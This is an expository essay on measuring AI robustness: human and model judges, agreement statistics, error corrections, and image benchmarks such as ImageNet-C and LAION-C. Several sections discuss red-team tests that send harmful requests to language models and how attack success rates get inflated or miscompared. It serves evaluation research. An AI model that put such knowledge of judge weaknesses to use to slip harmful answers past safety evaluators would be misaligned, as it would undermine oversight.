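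The results have other limits as evidence of robustness. The comparison leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven only limited miles. It combines many versions of the software, which gives a larger sample but means that the rates are not specific to the version now on the road. Waymo staff can also advise a car remotely when it meets something confusing, so the results are a fair test of the whole service, including these staff, but not of the neural networks alone.

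Human drivers crash more often late at night than during the day, but the mileage records for human drivers give only annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust its baseline for the time of day. The comparison understates its taxis' advantage if they drive an unusually large share of their miles at night, and overstates it if they drive mostly by day. An overall reduction of 82% is also compatible with a much smaller reduction at night.

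The five cities get hardly any snow, so the 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about how the cars drive in it.

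## Judging outputs after the system has produced them

Although testers can decide in advance what counts as a crash or a missed pedestrian, they can't list every good translation of a sentence or every good summary of a meeting. The same problem arises when they send harmful requests to a large language model (LLM), the kind of neural network behind chatbots, to check that it refuses. The model might refuse, refuse and then help anyway, or agree and write nonsense. Someone has to read the answer to find out, so a posteriori testing is more open to the charge of subjectivity than any other kind of test.

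Published tests of this kind are often hard to repeat, partly because many papers don't report what the judges were asked, which anyone repeating the test would need to know. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined how researchers use human judges to evaluate long texts written by language models, and found that only about half of the papers included the guidelines the judges followed. The overview *Natural Language Generation* (2025) also attributes some of the trouble to poor reporting, but adds that text quality is inherently difficult to measure objectively, if objective quality exists at all.

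### How a judging protocol works

A protocol can make judgements narrower and easier to check, though it can't remove them. The first step is to write down the criteria. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a separate list for each of 200 harmful questions, naming what an answer would have to contain to be of real use to someone with bad intentions. The lists have 4.3 items on average. The judge only has to decide whether each item is in the answer, rather than how harmful the answer is, and the score is the share of items present. The technicians at the crossing could similarly check whether anyone was still on the road when the cars got a green light, instead of whether the light behaved properly.

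Someone still had to choose the items, and six safety experts reviewed them. Huang and colleagues concede that their lists may leave out relevant details, and they count every item equally because they found that ranking items by severity was too subjective. An answer that contains one item out of four therefore gets the same score whether that item is very dangerous or fairly harmless.

The judges also need practice. Mei and colleagues, who had to judge 284 papers themselves, trained their three helpers for three weeks. Each helper labelled ten papers alone, went over the differences with the lead researchers and then labelled five more. The team clarified ambiguous definitions along the way. It also made the instructions deliberately lenient by giving a paper credit for reporting anything about an item, so the helpers never had to decide whether it had reported enough.

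Judges should not know which system produced an output. In the *IndicSafeEval* (2026) study of language models' safety, two native speakers scored each answer independently, after the researchers removed the models' names and shuffled the answers. If the city is comparing four companies' detectors, it should remove anything from the recordings that identifies the company.

Finally, the protocol needs a rule for disagreements, such as a majority vote among three judges or a discussion until they agree. Discussion can catch careless mistakes, but the judges may just defer to the most senior one. Recording each judge's independent verdict before any discussion is safer, because those verdicts are the only evidence of how much the judges disagreed.

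### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of outputs on which two judges give the same verdict. It can be misleading when nearly all outputs are acceptable, because two judges who pass almost everything will usually agree even if they barely look. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

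κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two judges each pass 90 of 100 translations, with these verdicts:

| | Second judge passes | Second judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| First judge passes | 85 | 5 |
| First judge fails | 5 | 5 |

The judges agree on 90 translations, so *p*ₒ = 0.90. If each had passed 90% at random, both would pass a translation 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so *p*ₑ = 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. It is so much lower than 90% because, as the table shows, both judges failed only five of the 15 translations that at least one of them failed.

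If each judge had instead passed 50 translations and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the table of verdicts it was computed from, and there is no single value above which judges are good enough.

Failures are rare in many robustness tests, so agreement can be much higher than kappa. Suppose two technicians each classify the same 1,000 events and report five failures, with no event on both lists. They agree on 990 events, all of them classified as non-failures, and kappa is slightly below zero.

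Agreement also depends on how finely outputs are graded. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had a language model grade pupils' short answers in science and compared its grades with experts' grades. The model matched the experts on 76% of answers when there were two possible grades (kappa 0.51) and on 57% when there were five (kappa 0.34). A pass-or-fail grade is easier to reproduce, but it doesn't distinguish a clumsy translation from a dangerous one.

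A high kappa is evidence that the result is reproducible, since another trained pair of judges would probably give similar verdicts. The verdicts may still be wrong if, for example, both judges of a medical translation miss the same incorrect dose. To check whether the verdicts are correct, testers need cases with known answers, like the staged crossings with actors.

### Turning human judgement into measurements

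Testers can also derive a requirement from people's judgements. The traffic office may want the detector to work with frost on the lens, but testers need to know how much frost. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) proposed in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the machine's either.

To find out what changes to an image people tolerate, researchers ran experiments with about 2,000 participants. Each saw an image for a fifth of a second and said whether it contained a car. The researchers tested eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and brightness. For each kind, they took 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and collected five people's answers for every image. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture.

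They measured the change on a scale from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1 (nothing recognisable left), using a formula that predicts how much visual information an image has lost. They then looked for the level at which people's performance fell significantly. For frost, people's accuracy stayed steady up to 0.84. Up to a second threshold, 0.91, they kept giving the same answer as for the original image, whether or not it was right. This second threshold is useful for a posteriori testing because it needs no answer key. A tester can add frost to thousands of unlabelled street images and count how often the network's answer changes.

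Here, many people make small judgements under controlled conditions, and other researchers can check the resulting number by repeating the experiment. Hu and colleagues partly checked their own results by recalculating them from two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and the curves hardly changed. But the threshold does not carry over to other kinds of picture. For a set of small, blurry images, the accuracy threshold for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84.

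None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but on the sharper photographs, frost within the tolerated range lowered the networks' accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. On the small images, the loss was between 1.9 and 5.3 points.

The test was also stricter with the networks than with people. People "tolerated" a level of frost unless the data showed a significant drop in their performance. A network passed only if the data showed with 95% confidence that its performance had not dropped at all. Even a network unaffected by frost would pass at most about one time in 20. A fairer test would allow a small margin, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did when it accepted a result up to 20% worse.

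Hu and four of the same colleagues later ran a larger experiment with 7,718 participants and 14 kinds of change (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*). They averaged accuracy over the whole range of damage, from an untouched image to an unrecognisable one, and found a larger gap between people and networks than earlier benchmarks had shown. No network of the time matched people across the full range. Some kinds of noise had similar effects on people but different effects on networks, so if two kinds of dirt look equally harmless to a technician, the city can't assume they are equally harmless to the detector.

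These experiments measure what people can see, but a city may reasonably demand more of a detector, such as the ability to detect a pedestrian in fog too thick for people to see through.

### Language models as judges

Reading thousands of outputs takes a long time, so testers increasingly use another language model to judge each output against given criteria. Two studies of how well this works seem to contradict each other.

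To check their model judges, Huang and colleagues drew 700 examples at random from 32,491 and asked two experts to label them independently. The experts agreed with each other on 93.43% of the examples. Agreement between each of three language models and each expert ranged from 88.54% to 97.14%. One of the models agreed with each expert more often than the experts agreed with each other.

Huang and colleagues reported only raw agreement. If each expert marked half of the examples as positive, 93.43% agreement means a kappa of 0.87. If each marked only a tenth, kappa is 0.63. Most answers in this study contained few of the listed items, so the actual kappa may be closer to the lower figure.

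*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reported a much worse result. The researchers collected outputs that four language models had produced under attacks meant to elicit harmful answers. People labelled 6,642 of these outputs on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted the top three points as harmful. They then tested four automatic judges, all from 2024, on a selection in which half of the outputs were harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

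Much of the contrast comes from how the two teams chose their samples. Huang and colleagues sampled from all outputs, including easy ones such as plain refusals. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, another automatic judge first screened the outputs, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. This saved much work because most attacks fail, but it also removed the cases that almost any judge gets right. One automatic judge had already misclassified all the harmless outputs that remained, so others were likely to misclassify them too.

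A judge could easily do well in one study and badly in the other. Suppose 90% of outputs are easy to judge, and the judge gets 99% of those right but only 55% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.55, or about 95%. That figure hides the fact that the judge is close to guessing on the outputs that decide whether an attack worked.

Nearly four out of five of the first judge's flags in the sample were false alarms. Of the 6,642 flagged outputs, people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. The text of the paper gives these shares as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but the percentages appear to be swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642.

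However, this sample can't show how many harmful outputs the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the outputs it passed. If it passed 100,000 outputs and 1% of them were harmful, it missed 1,000, which is large compared with the 1,437 it caught. The sample would look the same if the judge had missed none.

Testers can avoid this blind spot by also labelling some of the outputs that the judge passed. *ReproRepo* (2026) used a language model to decide whether a problem that an AI agent had found in software matched one that users had reported. A person then checked 100 pairs that the model had called matches and 50 that it had rejected. The person confirmed 84 of the 100 matches and considered six of the 50 rejected pairs to be matches too.

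From these figures the study calculates that the model found 93.3% of the true matches (84 out of 90), but that rate applies only to the sample. If the full data has ten rejected pairs for every accepted one, then 1,000 accepted pairs contain about 840 true matches, 10,000 rejected pairs contain about 1,200, and the model has found only 41% of the true matches. The person also saw the model's reasoning, though not its verdict, and may have been persuaded by it.

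The two studies of harmful answers also defined "harmful" differently. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled an answer harmful if the model was willing to comply, even if its instructions would never work. Huang and colleagues looked for specific, usable content. A response in which the model agrees to help but writes nonsense could therefore count as harmful in the first study and score zero in the second. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may come from these differing definitions, which better judges would not fix.

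The reliability of a judgment also depends on the judge and the type of harm. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two newer language models agreed with three human judges at least as well as the humans agreed with one another, though on only 80 examples. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that model judges are better at recognising explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Written criteria can also make model judges more consistent. With Huang and colleagues' lists of criteria, the average variance between the scores of different model judges was 0.008, compared with 0.043 to 0.045 for three earlier scoring systems.

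Asking several model judges is less helpful than it seems, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three of the judges were right on 51% to 59% of all outputs, but on only 17% to 30% of the outputs that the other judges had all got wrong. If their errors had been independent, the two ranges would have been about the same. For some requests, the model judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human judges.

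Asking one judge repeatedly has a similar weakness, because it can make the same mistake each time. Deng and colleagues ran their model ten times on each pupil's answer and passed the answer to a person if the runs disagreed too much. At the strictest setting, where all ten runs had to agree, the model still graded 86% of the answers itself. It got 19% of those wrong, compared with 23% at the most lenient setting.

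### Correcting for a judge's errors

An imperfect judge can still provide good evidence if testers know how often it errs. As in breast screening, they need its sensitivity (here the share of real failures that it flags) and its specificity (the share of acceptable outputs that it passes). Flags come from both real failures and false alarms, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

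Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 flags 30% of a system's outputs, the estimated failure rate is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or about 14%. Among 1,000 outputs, the judge would correctly flag about 129 of 143 failures and wrongly flag about 171 of 857 acceptable outputs, so more than half of its 300 flags would be false.

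*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the share of flags that are right, which gives 12.9% in this example. This correction removes the false alarms but does not add the 14 failures that the judge missed.

Testers estimate sensitivity and specificity from outputs that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. If the two figures above came from 100 known failures and 100 known acceptable outputs, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 24%. Having the judge read a million outputs instead of 1,000 would only narrow the interval to about 3% to 23%, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

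The city might do better without the model judge. If people labelled 200 outputs drawn at random and found 29 failures, the interval for the failure rate would be about 10% to 20%. Lee and colleagues calculated that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the corrected estimate can beat one made directly from the same number of human labels. The threshold is higher still if failures are rare or very common. None of the seven judges they tested on one popular benchmark was accurate enough, though a judge was on an easier benchmark.

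The formula doesn't help if the judge flags nothing, because the estimate is then zero or negative even if the judge misses most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, points out that a rate of zero from such a judge puts no limit on the true failure rate unless testers also have human labels. Suppose human labels show that a judge catches one failure in five, and it flags none of 2,995 randomly chosen outputs. By the zero-failure rule, the flag rate is below 1 in 1,000, so the failure rate is below 5 in 1,000.

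Small error rates also add up when testers judge many outputs. Some safety tests count a request as a failure if the judge flags any of the answers to it. If the judge has a specificity of 0.98 and all 100 answers are harmless, the chance of at least one false flag is 87%.

### When the error rates change

The correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the outputs under test as on those that people labelled. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers, using a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 measured on 164 pairs. The paper lists the assumption that these rates stay constant as a limitation.

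Correcting for the judge's errors often fails when testers compare two systems. Suppose two chatbots both fail on 14.3% of requests, but the second writes in a style that sets off more false alarms. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.8 for the first and 0.7 for the second, so it flags 30% of the first one's answers and 38.6% of the second's. If the tester corrects both with the first chatbot's figures, the second appears to fail 26.5% of the time. The correction widens the gap between them from 8.6 percentage points to 12.2 because it divides the difference in flag rates by 0.7, which is the first chatbot's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

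The worse the judge, the smaller that divisor and the larger the distortion. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this with biology questions that have an answer key, so each model's true accuracy is known. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a model judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the false gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The divisor was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, on which the judge did little better than guessing.

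Measuring the judge's errors separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful, from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. A different method, which relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, did put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. Fiedler advises testers to report the judge's error rates for each model and to weaken their claims when those rates are high or differ a lot.

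*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides evidence that a judge's accuracy commonly differs between the models it evaluates. On answers to undisguised harmful requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another. These differences make it risky to compare attack success rates between models.

Robustness tests are especially vulnerable to this problem because they change the conditions, which can affect the judge as well as the system. Suppose the detector misses 4% of pedestrians on dry days and 5% in rain. The technicians spot 95% of the misses in clear video but only 70% in video blurred by rain. They will report a miss rate of 3.8% in dry weather and 3.5% in rain, so the detector will seem to work slightly better in rain. The technicians could agree on every event, with a kappa of 1, and the reported rates would still be wrong. To correct them, the city has to stage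 crossings both in rain and on dry days and measure how many misses the technicians overlook in each condition.

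## Benchmarks

Nobody has to judge a benchmark's outputs afterwards, as the technicians do with their recordings, so other people can usually get the same score. That doesn't make the score a measure of robustness. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the extreme example of counting the sevens in a bicycle's serial number. Everyone would get the same count, but it would be useless for comparing bicycles. Such a count lacks validity, the extent to which a test measures what people say it measures. Most problems with robustness benchmarks concern validity, and most of these problems come from choices the designers made before anyone ran the test.

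### ImageNet-C

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that people sorted into 1,000 categories, such as "goldfish" or "throne". In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) took the 50,000 photographs that researchers use for testing and digitally corrupted them in 15 ways. The corruptions include several kinds of noise and blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital damage such as heavy compression. Each has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. They wanted a common test partly to stop researchers from changing the criteria for success or selecting the results they liked.

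The score compares a network with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. Let *E*(*s*, *c*) be the share of photographs that the network gets wrong under corruption *c* at severity *s*, and let *A*(*s*, *c*) be the same share for AlexNet. The corruption error is

CE(*c*) = [*E*(1, *c*) + … + *E*(5, *c*)] / [*A*(1, *c*) + … + *A*(5, *c*)].

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions, usually given as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network from 2015, scored 76.7.

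A second version of the score subtracts each network's error on undamaged photographs before dividing, so that it measures how much the network deteriorates. The two versions can disagree. Suppose AlexNet gets 44% of undamaged photographs wrong and 79% of damaged ones, while a newer network gets 24% and 61% wrong. The newer network's corruption error is 61/79, or 77%. But its error rose by 37 percentage points and AlexNet's by 35, so its relative score is 37/35, or 106%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that from AlexNet to ResNet, networks made fewer errors on damaged photographs, but their robustness declined slightly by the relative measure.

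The relative score is closer to the ISO/IEC definition of robustness, which is about maintaining performance. A city that wants to know how many pedestrians its detector will miss needs the absolute score. The benchmark's formulas don't determine which score should be called "robustness".

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. The choice of baseline can change the ranking, although they write that any baseline will do, even one that gets everything wrong. Suppose AlexNet gets 50% wrong under changed brightness and 90% wrong under noise. Network A gets 30% and 60% wrong, and network B gets 40% and 48% wrong. A has the better average when AlexNet is the baseline, with 63% to B's 67%, but B has the better average when the baseline gets everything wrong, with 44% to A's 45%.

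Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the world, but their score weights all 15 corruptions equally. Frosted-glass blur therefore counts as much as a change in brightness, which is far more common in most camera images. ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet under changed brightness and 89% as many under frosted-glass blur, so its average depends heavily on how the corruptions are weighted. Because the benchmark provides separate results for each corruption, a city that knows its own operational profile can reweight them.

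Getting the same score is easier but still takes some care. The published images are lightly compressed, which damages them slightly more. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, applied the corruptions without saving the images in compressed form and warned that this can affect results, especially for fine-grained corruptions. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) also notes that researchers had used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C. Two laboratories can avoid the problem by using the same files and code.

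### Whether gains carry over to other corruptions

A network could score well on ImageNet-C simply because it had been trained on the same 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discouraged training on them and asked researchers to disclose it if they did, but allowed training on other distortions. Many teams used data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images.

Mintun and colleagues suspected that some of the permitted alterations were too similar to the test. In a small experiment, they trained networks on images made by overlaying several shifted copies of a photograph. Overlaid copies look like motion blur, so these networks handled it much better than an ordinary network, even though they had not been trained on it. The researchers then measured how visually similar 512 combinations of alterations were to the corruptions. For 12 of the 15 corruptions,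 networks tended to make clearly fewer errors when their training images had included something similar.

To find out how much this inflated the scores, they built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like the originals. They set the severities so that the new set was about as hard as the old one for a network with standard training. They fixed this procedure before looking at the augmentation methods' results. The table gives the share of photographs that networks got wrong after several kinds of training.

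| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions | Improvement over standard training, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 and 2.0 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 and 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 and 1.1 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 and 9.4 points |

All seven augmentation methods in the study did worse on the new corruptions, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, matched AugMix on the old test but fell behind even AutoAugment on the new one. If the designers had left out two of the ten new corruptions, Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment would have had almost no advantage over standard training.

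AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half of their gains. Five other networks whose robustness came mainly from other techniques showed no consistent decline, and three of them did better on the new set.

The result can be understood as a sampling problem. ImageNet-C has 3.75 million images, enough to measure a network's error on its 15 corruptions very precisely. But those 15 are only a small sample of possible corruptions, and they were not chosen at random. More photographs would not help, just as more frames from the same 100 drives would add little to the detector manufacturer's evidence. Mintun and colleagues recommend keeping a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. The city could do this by asking someone other than the manufacturer to choose several conditions and keep them secret until the test.

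### Newer benchmarks

Researchers still use corruptions of this kind. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) applies 20 of them to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. But it is now much harder to keep the test corruptions out of the training data, because developers train image models on enormous collections of pictures from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection and easily found pictures with the same noise, blur, weather and compression as ImageNet-C. A model may therefore score well because it saw similar damage in training, rather than because it copes with unfamiliar damage.

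Li and colleagues responded with six distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. They tested 19 people on them in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, whereas a few years earlier people had been far ahead.

They also trained one model on the six distortions used in the test. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on photographs covered with stray image patches, and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, while its accuracy on undamaged photographs fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. The model had learned to handle these particular distortions, so its new scores would greatly exaggerate its ability to handle unexpected inputs.

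No street camera will produce a mosaic of other photographs, so LAION-C may be a good test of how models handle unfamiliar distortions, but the city would learn little from it about rain. The absolute scores also depend on how the designers tuned the test. Li and colleagues picked distortions that were hard for models of the time, and set the highest intensity so that either people or one particular network could do no better than guess.

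Another assumption of ImageNet-C is that more severe damage makes a picture harder to classify. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models under 133 kinds and degrees of damage. On a benchmark called MMBench, severe darkening lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points on average, while mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. The largest drop for any model, 34 points, came from changes to resolution or geometry. Depending on the model, between 64% and 91% of mild corruptions lowered accuracy by no more than one point, so an average over all of them would hide the few that matter.

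Saxena and colleagues also asked the questions without showing the pictures, which few robustness tests do. On MMBench, the model Qwen3-VL-4B answered 88.4% correctly with the pictures and 40.2% without them. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, it got 31.5% with the pictures and 24.4% without. Because the pictures added so little on MMMU-Pro, damaging them could not lower the score much, and the model's average score was about half a point higher with damaged pictures than with intact ones. Judged only by its drop on MMMU-Pro, the model would seem perfectly robust, but one kind of damage lowered its MMBench score by 26.3 points.

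The most accurate network may not be the most robust either. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes another benchmark, with 14 corruptions, on which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

### A test set rebuilt from scratch

Even when the images are uncorrupted, a benchmark score can depend on small decisions by the people who collect and label them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images, following the original method as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and period and gave annotators the same instructions. Every network they tested was less accurate on the new images, most by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a drop equal to about five years of progress on ImageNet.

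Chance could not explain the drop in accuracy, because it would move a score on 10,000 images by only about one point. The new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so better networks lost slightly less, and the ranking hardly changed. This counts against a more plausible explanation, that researchers had spent a decade adjusting their networks to the old test images. If that had caused the drop, the newest networks should have lost the most, because they had the most opportunity to benefit from such adjustment.

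Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder than the originals. When they used only the easiest candidate images, the networks almost exactly regained their original scores. The difference in difficulty was puzzling because they had tried to match the original images. They measured difficulty by selection frequency, the share of annotators who agree that a photograph shows what its label says. About ten annotators looked at each photograph, and the researchers then chose new photographs so that the selection frequencies matched those of ImageNet.

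Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found the flaw in this matching. They illustrate it with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair ones that landed heads each time. These have the same record as the rigged coins, but over the next ten flips they will land heads only about half the time.

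The same thing happens with photographs. Suppose that 90% of annotators recognise the object in an easy photograph and 60% in a hard one. Suppose also that 90% of ImageNet's photographs are easy, because its makers had already filtered them, but only half of the new candidates are. The chance that exactly eight of ten annotators accept a photograph is 19.4% if it is easy and 12.1% if it is hard. Among photographs with this result, 94% of those from ImageNet are easy, compared with 62% of the new candidates. The new test set therefore contains a larger share of hard photographs than the old one, even though nobody made a biased judgement.

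Engstrom and colleagues had 40 annotators look at each image and measured average selection frequencies of 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not account for 3.6 ± 1.5 percentage points of the original 11.7-point drop, so selection had caused about 70% of the drop. This supports the earlier conclusion that the new images were harder and explains why they were harder despite the matching.

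Whether a network scored 83% or 72% depended largely on how readily anonymous annotators had accepted the photographs, even though the scores in both studies look as objective as any in the field. No one judged a network's answers, and anybody with the files can recalculate the results. The ranking of the networks was much less sensitive to the annotators' decisions, so the benchmark was better evidence of which network was best than of how good each one was.

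The same thing could easily happen to the city's 5,000 street images. Suppose one pedestrian in ten is hard to make out, and the detector finds 99% of the clear ones and 70% of the others, or 96.1% overall. If the labelers throw out every figure they can't agree on, only clear pedestrians remain, and the detector scores 99%.

### Wrong labels

Annotators also make plain mistakes. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues drew attention to label errors in the test sets of widely used benchmarks. If 100 of the city's 5,000 images have wrong labels, a perfect detector scores 98%. Suppose all 100 labels mark a shop-window mannequin as a pedestrian. A second detector that makes the same mistake and also gets 50 other images wrong scores 99%, even though it is wrong about 150 images. Errors like these matter most when the top-ranked systems are only a point or two apart.

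Benchmarks can hide a lack of robustness because people find it harder to label pictures taken in bad conditions. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians appear in a benchmark's rain images and the annotators overlook 50 of them, mostly dark figures in the background. If a detector misses 70 pedestrians, including 40 of those 50, the benchmark records only 30 misses among 950 labelled pedestrians, or 3.2%, when the true rate is 7%. A second annotator working from the same blurred images may overlook the same people. Labels from another source, such as an infrared camera that filmed the same scenes, would help more.

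### Tests against attackers

Fixed test sets have a further weakness when someone wants the system to fail. Unlike rain, an attacker can study a defence and look for something it doesn't cover. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption as average performance over the unintended damage that occurs in practice, and robustness to attack as performance under the worst change an attacker could make within some limit.

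A network that withstands every attack in a fixed set may still fail against one outside it. Wang and colleagues therefore say that such tests give only an upper bound on robustness to attack. The bound has often been far too high. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted in 2019 that new attacks often defeated new defences quickly, with a few exceptions.

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image networks, reduces this problem in two ways. It tests the defences with the same set of strong attacks, so their inventors can't choose weak attacks. It also lowers a defence's score when outsiders show that another attack works better against it. The scores still reflect only the attacks people have found so far.

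### What a score estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a general method for deciding whether two scores are comparable. They developed it for tests in which people or programs try to make a language model give harmful answers, and the score is the share of attempts that succeed. Testers should first name each score's estimand, the quantity in the world that the score is meant to estimate. They should then check that the two estimands are comparable before asking whether each score is a valid measurement of its estimand.

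They illustrate the second step with medicine. No competent researcher would call a new treatment worse because fewer patients survived three years with it than survived two years with the old one. But AI researchers have made similar comparisons. In one published study, a new attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%, but a program had picked the most promising of 392 answers to each request for the new attack, while the researchers had looked at only one answer for the old attack.

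Counting rules of this kind have a large effect. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

If a system has an independent 2% chance of failing on each attempt, its chance of failing at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Its failure rate can therefore be correctly reported as 2% if each attempt is scored separately, or as about 64% if any failure in a set of 50 attempts makes the whole set a failure.

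Testers need more than the average miss rate per frame to work out how many pedestrians a detector will lose and for how long. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 2% of frames, and each person is in view for 50 frames. If the misses fall at random, the detector loses 64% of pedestrians at least once, usually for a tenth of a second. If it instead misses one person in 50 in every frame and always detects the others, it loses only 2% of pedestrians, but for the whole crossing. The second detector is far more dangerous, though its score per frame is the same.

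Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in language models. As they adjusted a setting to make answers more varied, the success rate for single answers stayed at about 20% over most of the range. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose, because the successes were spread over more requests. They also reexamined a study that had given elaborate methods about 50 tries each but plain requests only one. When they gave the plain requests 50 tries, with varied answers, 83% succeeded at least once. The best method in the study had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

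Their last step, validity, depends on the test cases as well as the judge, whose error rates may differ between systems. They looked at ten requests that one benchmark used to test whether models break a company's rules on political activity. Complying with only one of them would clearly break the rules, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A model that sensibly answers the harmless ones gets a worse safety score. Standardising the benchmark would not fix this, since every laboratory would then use the same unsuitable requests.

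Chance is a simpler problem, but benchmark designers often neglect it. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that few used statistical tests to compare models. Suppose two models get 80% and 82% on separate sets of 500 questions. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in favour of the first to 7 in favour of the second, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. Using the same questions for both models usually narrows the interval, if the tester compares their answers question by question.

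### What design rules can remove

ISO/IEC's December 2025 draft of Part 3 addresses several of these problems. National standards bodies collected comments on it in early 2026. The draft covers statistical methods, but its rules apply unchanged to benchmarks. Testers must document and justify their choice of data. When they measure the drop in performance under changed conditions, they must set the threshold before the assessment.

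"Subjective" can mean that someone's judgement affects the result, that observers disagree, that the tester chose what to test, or that the verdict depends on values. The table shows the effect of these rules and of three others that the evidence above supports.

| Rule | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the answer key and the scoring code first | Judgement about each output | Judgement in the labels |
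| Have several people label each image separately, and publish their disagreements | Dependence on one observer | Mistakes that all the observers share |
| Document and justify the choice of data | Hidden choices about what to test | The choices themselves |
| Measure the drop between normal and changed conditions | Personal impressions of whether the system "copes" | The choice of conditions and metric |
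| Set the threshold in advance | The freedom to fit the verdict to the result | The values behind the threshold |
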